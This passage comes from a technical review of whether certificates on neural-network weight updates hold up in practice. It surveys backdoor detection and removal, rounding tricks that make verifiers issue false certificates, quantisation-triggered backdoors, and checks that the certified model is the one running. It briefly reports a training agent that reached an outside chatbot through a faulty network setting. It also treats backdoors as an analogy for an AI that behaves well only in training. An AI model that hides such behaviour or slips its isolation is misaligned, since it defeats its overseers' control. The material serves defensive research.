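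None of these theorems covers ordinary fine-tuning, in which honest updates come from training on real data. Backdoors in such updates may still be undetectable, but proving it would require a mathematical description of what honest updates look like, and no one has a usable one for large pre-trained models.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Detection may be easier if the defender waits for a suspicious input instead of judging the model in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

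1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from a known class.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

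The trigger must be random because an attacker who knew it from the start could choose an original function that already gave an odd answer there, then "plant" the backdoor by changing that answer to a normal one. The defender would have no more reason to suspect the backdoored function than the original.

If computing power is unlimited, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. The defender can win almost every time if ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, is far smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. For a VC dimension of 1,000, that means far fewer than one input in 1,000.

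The defender learns from small random samples of the model's answers, using each sample to predict the answer on the suspicious input, then takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the majority prediction differs from the model's answer, the defender rejects the input. Rare backdoors are easier to catch this way, because the samples are less likely to include altered answers. However, the general method takes exponential time, and large networks tend to have very high VC dimensions.

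Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable. A defender can sometimes do better by looking at the function's structure. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to check whether the suspicious input reaches an unusually deep leaf.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works against obfuscated backdoors for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The backdoor can change the answer on a single input, and a defender given both the circuit and that input can still do hardly better than guess whether the answer was changed. The defender can't predict the original answer from the circuit's other answers, because the original function's answers look random, and can't find the change by reading the circuit, because the obfuscation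 hides whether that answer is a special case.

Information about how the function was made could make a backdoor detectable. In the proof, a defender with the secret used to build the original function could easily detect the trigger. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates only when it seems to be in training. They point out that developers looking for such behaviour could examine the whole training process.

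A defender with a trusted base model could also run it on the suspicious input and compare its answer with the fine-tuned model's. But fine-tuning is meant to change some answers, so a disagreement alone doesn't identify the trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences try to make a backdoor harmless without determining whether it exists. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a defence that averages the model's outputs over several noisy copies of an input. Nearby inputs then get similar outputs, whatever the weights are. This result applies to models with a bounded numerical output, and the averaged model stays accurate only if the true answers vary smoothly.

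The defender also has to know roughly how much the trigger changes an input. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change, and raising the noise level to counter this reduces accuracy. This method wouldn't remove the collisions of Bogdanov and colleagues either, because the averages for two colliding inputs would also be almost the same.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes reduce or remove a backdoor using only the model's answers. The guarantee depends on regularities in the true answers, which the attacker doesn't control.

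For example, suppose the correct rule is y = 3x and the defender distrusts the model's answer at x = 5. The defender picks a random number, such as 7, and asks the model for its answers at 7 and at 7 + 5 = 12. Subtracting the first answer from the second, 36 − 21, gives the correct value of 15 without using the suspicious input. A rare backdoor is unlikely to affect either of these randomly chosen inputs.

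According to Christiano and colleagues, the 2024 results include efficient defences for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. Nobody has found a comparable rule for what counts as a good answer to an arbitrary prompt, so these guarantees don't extend to general-purpose language models.

Further fine-tuning on clean data, a common remedy, does not reliably remove a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models on 1% of the training data for 20 passes. The trigger's success rate fell from 60.8% to 21.9% for a ResNet-18 trained on traffic signs, but stayed at 99% or higher for two other networks, both trained on CIFAR-10.

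Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can convert any neural network into one that computes the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent. They left open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors can be made to survive gradient descent in this way. The conversion adds a layer, so a reviewer would notice it in an update that is supposed to keep the base model's architecture.

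## Whether the certificate still holds when the model is run

A proof about stored weights describes a mathematical function. The system that answers users computes this function with rounded numbers, often after converting the weights to a smaller format, and combines it with prompts, tools and other software. Any of these can break a guarantee that holds for the stored weights.

### Rounding and the order of addition

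Most verifiers treat weights and inputs as real numbers, for which the order of addition doesn't matter. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round the result of each step. In the common 64-bit format, whole numbers just above 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) are two apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. Adding the same three numbers in two different orders then gives two different answers:

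- (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0
- (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

A layer of a large network adds up thousands of products in an order that depends on the software, the processor and the workload. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that language-model servers process requests in batches and that changing the batch size can change this order. The scores for one user's request can therefore depend slightly on other users' requests. *DiFR* (2025) adds that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, other requests can also affect which parts a token goes through.

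These differences are usually too small to change which token scores highest. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that when two tokens are almost tied, rounding can swap their order, and the rest of the text may then differ.

The toy network's certificate still holds after rounding, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. The value of 1.1x1 + x2 is never below x1 − x2, so h1 is never below h2, even after rounding, and y stays at or above 0. Such a simple argument is rarely possible for larger networks.

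### Verifiers that missed the difference

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network might produce.

A digit classifier can be altered so that its behaviour depends on the number format or the order of addition. One altered version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a GPU, classified 0.11% correctly when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

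Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration missed the hidden behaviour in two of the four tests, so none was practically sound. In one, the network misbehaved in a number format that the verifier wasn't using, a mismatch that could easily happen in practice. The other involved unusual orders of addition that never occurred in the eight environments they tried. They argue that verifiers should cover these orders anyway, because listing every order that a complex system might use is very hard.

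Covering every order of addition may require much more computation. Interval arithmetic that follows one order gives valid bounds on the real-number result, but another order can produce a rounded result outside them. Szász and colleagues prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find the lowest possible result, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general. If the deployed system always uses the same order, precision and rounding, bound propagation that follows them exactly is sound, but the certificate then applies only to that environment.

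A verifier can avoid searching for the worst order by using looser bounds. In the three-number example, each of the two additions is off by at most 1, so every order gives a result between −1 and 3. For longer sums of large numbers, the range can become so wide that the verifier cannot prove some true properties.

### Adding a margin for rounding

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) develops a practical version of this approach for simple ReLU networks. It extends an existing certifier that uses a Lipschitz constant to check whether a small change to an image could change how the network classifies it. The existing certifier's own calculations have no rounding errors, but they assume that the network's calculations have none either.

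Murray searched for false certificates on three normally trained image classifiers, using the usual limits on image changes, and found none. Murray then altered the networks' biases in ways that almost cancelled out in real arithmetic but greatly magnified the rounding errors. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 0.25% of its certificates were now false. The figures for the other two classifiers were 2.5% and 7.9%.

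A malicious supplier could do the same, since the supplier controls the weights. A limit on the norm of the update would catch this particular attack, which changes individual biases by a million or more.

Murray's certifier calculates how much rounding could change the outputs and requires the winning class to lead by that much more. It rejected every certificate that the search had shown to be false, and it takes milliseconds per image. The extra requirement ruled out few valid certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network at higher precision before deployment recovered most of them. Murray checked the theory in a proof assistant, but not the separate program that issues the certificates.

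Another option is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that this turns the task into ordinary software verification, where rounding is part of the program.

### What counts as a counterexample

A similar problem arises in the verification competition when a tool submits a counterexample. Earlier rules allowed small violations of the specification's limits, including the limits on the input. Two contradictory answers could then both be right, because one tool might prove the property for the permitted inputs while another found a violation just outside them.

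In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. They ran the network on that input with fixed software and checked the output. A clear violation overrode any other tool's claim to have proved the property. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still got full points, but its counterexample couldn't be used against other tools.

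For example, suppose y must be at least 0 and the organisers' run gives 0.00005. A tool that reported a violation and a tool that reported a proof could both get full points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since their own run also involves rounding. A reviewer can avoid such borderline cases by requiring a proof that y stays above 0 by more than the largest possible rounding error.

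### Converting the weights to a smaller format

Quantisation can make a safe update unsafe by rounding the weights. The one-weight network y = wx from the first section must return at least x for inputs between 0 and 1, and it meets this requirement when w = 1.1. If the quantised format holds only multiples of 0.8, w is rounded to 0.8 and the network violates the requirement. Every weight between 0.4 and 1.2 is rounded to 0.8, so a certificate for the original weight doesn't apply to the rounded one.

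The reviewer needs a certificate for the converted weights. The reviewer can verify the converted network directly or bound its difference from the original with a tool such as QEBVerif. If the reviewer has a certified box of weights, it may be enough to check that the converted weights are inside it. This last check doesn't cover systems that also round the values passed between layers.

A model can behave well at full precision and badly after quantisation, and a malicious supplier can cause this. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) propose a defence called QVec in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*. It quantises the model once to measure how far each weight moves, shifts the original weights in the opposite direction, and quantises the result. The defender tries several shift sizes and considers only those that keep, for example, at least 95% of the model's accuracy.

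On a ResNet-18 image classifier with 8-bit weights, QVec reduced the attack's success rate from 98.24% to 0.14%, while accuracy fell from 90.2% to 88.8%. Another attack made the language model Gemma-2B insert chosen keywords into its answers. At 8 bits, QVec reduced the share of answers containing them from 92.9% to 0.07%, the same share as before quantisation. It did equally well in NF4, a 4-bit format, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 38.9 to 31.9. Adding random noise to the weights gave similar results in NF4.

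These figures may be optimistic, because the published algorithm picks the shift with the lowest attack success rate, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't measure that rate. Yang and colleagues also assume predictable rounding and don't claim to remove ordinary backdoors. Weights repaired with QVec would still need a certificate.

### Prompts, sampling and tools

A language model's input is everything it receives, which can include the developer's instructions, earlier messages and text retrieved from the web, as well as the user's question. If the reviewer defines the certified set of inputs using the user's question alone, a new instruction or a retrieved page can take the full input outside that set.

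Even prompt formatting can affect how a model behaves. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that identical open-weight models have performed differently across providers, which is consistent with differences in prompt templates, quantisation and software.

The network outputs a list of scores, and separate software uses them to choose each token. If a proof shows that a forbidden token never has the highest score, a system that always picks the highest-scoring token will never produce it. But if the system samples tokens at random and the forbidden one has a probability of 0.1%, it will appear about once in every 1,000 draws.

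When a model uses tools, the consequences of its outputs also depend on the software around it. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot. The agent was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a faulty network setting let it connect. A reviewer could not have discovered that setting by examining the weights.

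### Combining adapters

Two adapters that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, suppose a network has two layers of one weight each and computes y = w2 × w1 × x, where x is between 0 and 1 and y must not exceed 2. Both weights are 0.5 in the base model, so y is at most 0.25. One adapter adds 1 to w1 and another adds 1 to w2. Either one alone raises the maximum to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Both together raise it to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which exceeds the limit. Adding their separate increases of 0.5 to the base maximum would give only 1.25.

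A certificate for one adapter on one base model doesn't cover combinations of adapters, and there are too many combinations to check individually. A library of 100 adapters has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

A certified box partly solves the problem of combining adapters. If each adapter uses at most half of the permitted change to every weight, any two added together stay inside the box. For groups of up to ten, each adapter could use only a tenth, which may be too little to learn anything useful.

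### Showing that the certified model is the one running

A hash can show that a file contains the certified weights, but not that the server is using that file. To check this, a checker can rerun some requests on a trusted copy of the model and compare the results. According to *DiFR*, the checker can require identical results if the model, software and device are fixed and the software gives the same result regardless of how requests are batched. If the system samples tokens at random, the checker also needs the random numbers the system used.

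Providers often use different processors and software, so an honest provider's results may not match exactly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that thousands of completions requested from OpenAI's API with fixed random seeds differed at only a small number of token positions. Widespread differences would therefore be suspicious.

*TAO* (2025) presents a protocol that accepts small rounding differences. It sets a tolerance for each type of operation, using floating-point theory and measured errors. If two parties disagree about a result, they narrow the dispute to a single operation and recheck only that one. The protocol doesn't require trusted hardware, but the certificate needs enough margin to cover the accepted differences.

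Checking only a sample of requests can miss a rare substitution. Suppose the checker reruns a random 1% of requests and always recognises an answer from the wrong model. It will catch a provider who switches models for 100 requests about 63% of the time, but one who switches for a single request only 1% of the time.

### Using a certificate in a safety case

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

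OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes four kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. As 日本時事新聞 reports, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The reviews cover the model and its safeguards. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet rely on the model's training alone to prevent harm. Before staff can use the model, OpenAI tests how it behaves, partly by replaying records of coding work.

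OpenAI publishes evaluation results in a system card when it releases a model. The headings in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) include biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, safeguards and threat modelling. None of these headings refers to weight-based certificates.

Such a certificate could still support one part of a safety case. The most realistic use would be for a small network that acts as a safeguard, since verifiers can handle some networks of that size. Suppose a small classifier screens an agent's requests to delete files, and the developer fine-tunes it. The safety case would need evidence for several claims:

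| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The updated classifier blocks every request in a defined set | A proof from the weights |
| The result still holds after rounding | A bound on rounding errors |
| The server runs the certified classifier | A file hash and reruns of sampled requests |
| The defined set includes the dangerous requests | Tests and expert judgement |
| The agent can't delete files without going through the classifier | A review of the sandbox and attempts to escape it |

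The weights provide the evidence for the first claim and much of the evidence for the second. The September incident shows how the last claim could fail even if the proof about the classifier were correct.

If the developer has certified a region of weights for the classifier, later updates inside that region wouldn't need a new proof for the first claim. The developer would still have to confirm that the server had loaded the new weights. Even if the weights stayed the same, a change to the server's software could require a new rounding bound, and giving the agent another way to delete files would require a new review of the sandbox.
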